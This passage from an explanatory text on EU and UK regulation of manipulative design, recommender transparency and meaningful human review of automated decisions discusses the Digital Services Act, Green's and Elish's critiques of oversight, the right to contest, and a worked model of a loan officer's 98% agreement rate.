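- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes most everyday steering. A reader steered to a sponsored book, for example, loses very little. A pension app that deceives savers about a 1% yearly charge is more likely to meet it, because the loss grows large over decades and the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. The agent in the analysts' trial would probably be lawful however much was at stake, since it argued honestly and openly.

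The Digital Services Act covers recommender systems on platforms such as social networks and online marketplaces. Article 27 requires a platform to set out in plain language the main parameters of its recommender, including which criteria matter most and why. The platform must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

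A feed of the newest posts or a list of what is most popular in the country would meet this requirement, but neither has to be the default. The option may come too late for some users, since people on X who switched the algorithm off kept the opinions they had. Neither Article helps the saver if her list of funds comes from her pension provider's own app, which probably isn't an online platform under the Act.

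### When oversight protects the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Worse, he argues, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without having to defend them on their merits.

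There is good evidence for the first claim, since people with the final say often fail to improve on the machine. The second is harder to establish, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have dropped if they couldn't have promised oversight. The study of bank customers by Yang and colleagues offers some indirect support, since a banker's involvement reassured customers without making the advice more accurate. Voters might likewise find an algorithm more acceptable because a person is involved, even if that person doesn't improve its decisions.

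Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. This standard is much tougher than Article 14's, and it seems right where a mistake can deprive someone of a home or a benefit.

Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a system fails, the nearest human, often its supervisor, can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The operators still received much of the blame,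 even though the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

A person can use the system to avoid blame and still be blamed for the outcome. A loan officer may follow the system because overruling it would expose her to blame, and then be blamed anyway when a borrower defaults, because her name is on the form.

### Someone to contest the decision with

Defenders of human review can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a reviewer's job is also to give the affected person someone to contest the decision with, not only to catch the machine's errors. An applicant may know that the unpaid debt on her file belongs to a stranger with the same name. A reviewer who hears this has a specific claim to check, which is far easier than noticing one bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones. Reviewing only contested decisions also takes less time. If a bank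 handles 10,000 applications a year and 300 people contest the result, spending 20 minutes on each contested case takes 100 hours, while spending 20 minutes on every application would take more than 3,300.

People need to know the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that telling them how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

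This is a good reason for reviewing decisions afterwards, but a weaker one for having a person check every decision before it takes effect. Later review also helps only people who complain, and those with the most to lose may have the least time or confidence to complain.

Article 22 guarantees the right to contest a decision only when it was solely automated, so a bank can leave applicants with fewer rights by giving an officer just enough influence that the decision no longer counts as solely automated. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for loans. Under rules that member states were due to apply from November 2026, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a review whenever automated processing played any part in assessing their credit.

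### A loan officer who agrees 98% of the time

Suppose a loan officer approves 98% of a system's recommendations, whether they are to grant a loan or to refuse one. That sounds like a rubber stamp, but the figure alone can't settle it. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that she overrules, and $f$ the share of sound ones that she overrules. Then

$$\text{share overruled} = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

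Very different officers can arrive at the same 2%. Here are two of them, each with 1,000 applications:

| | Careful officer | Careless officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones she overrules | 18 | 2 |
| Sound ones she overrules | 2 | 18 |
| Recommendations she approves | 98% | 98% |

The careful officer catches nearly all the mistakes of a good system, while the careless one has a worse system and overrules it no better than random. The bank can't tell them apart from its loan records, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. As with users who approve an agent's plans, it would have to plant some mistakes, such as an income with a missing zero, to see which officer catches them.

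It also matters which recommendations she overrules. Suppose the system recommends refusing 300 of the 1,000 applicants. If all 20 of her changes turn approvals into refusals, those 300 are still refused, and the decision was in effect automated for them, which puts them in much the same position as OQ. If all 20 turn refusals into approvals, she has reversed about 7% of the recommended refusals, a modest but real influence.

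Other facts are also relevant under the regulators' guidance. Her authority is doubtful if she needs a manager's signature to overrule the system but not to agree with it. She can't consider all the relevant data if she sees only a score and not the applicant's payslips. The time she has for each application also matters. She has less than ten minutes for each if the 1,000 applications are a month's work, but more than an hour and a half if they are a year's work.

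If a reviewer catches few planted errors, never reverses a refusal and sees only the score, her approval is a token gesture under the EU guidance and would be hard to call meaningful under the UK Act. The applicants would then have the rights that come with an automated decision. If she reads the full file, catches most planted errors and can freely overrule the system, the decision is human under both tests, even if she agrees with it 98% of the time.

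Another check would be to give her a sample of files without the recommendation. If she refuses nearly everyone the system refused, her 98% reflects agreement. If she refuses only 60% of them, the recommendation is changing many of her decisions. When the score comes from an outside agency, the second result would be strong evidence that the bank "draws strongly" on it. Even an officer who reads every file and has full authority could get this result, because she normally sees the system's answer while reading.
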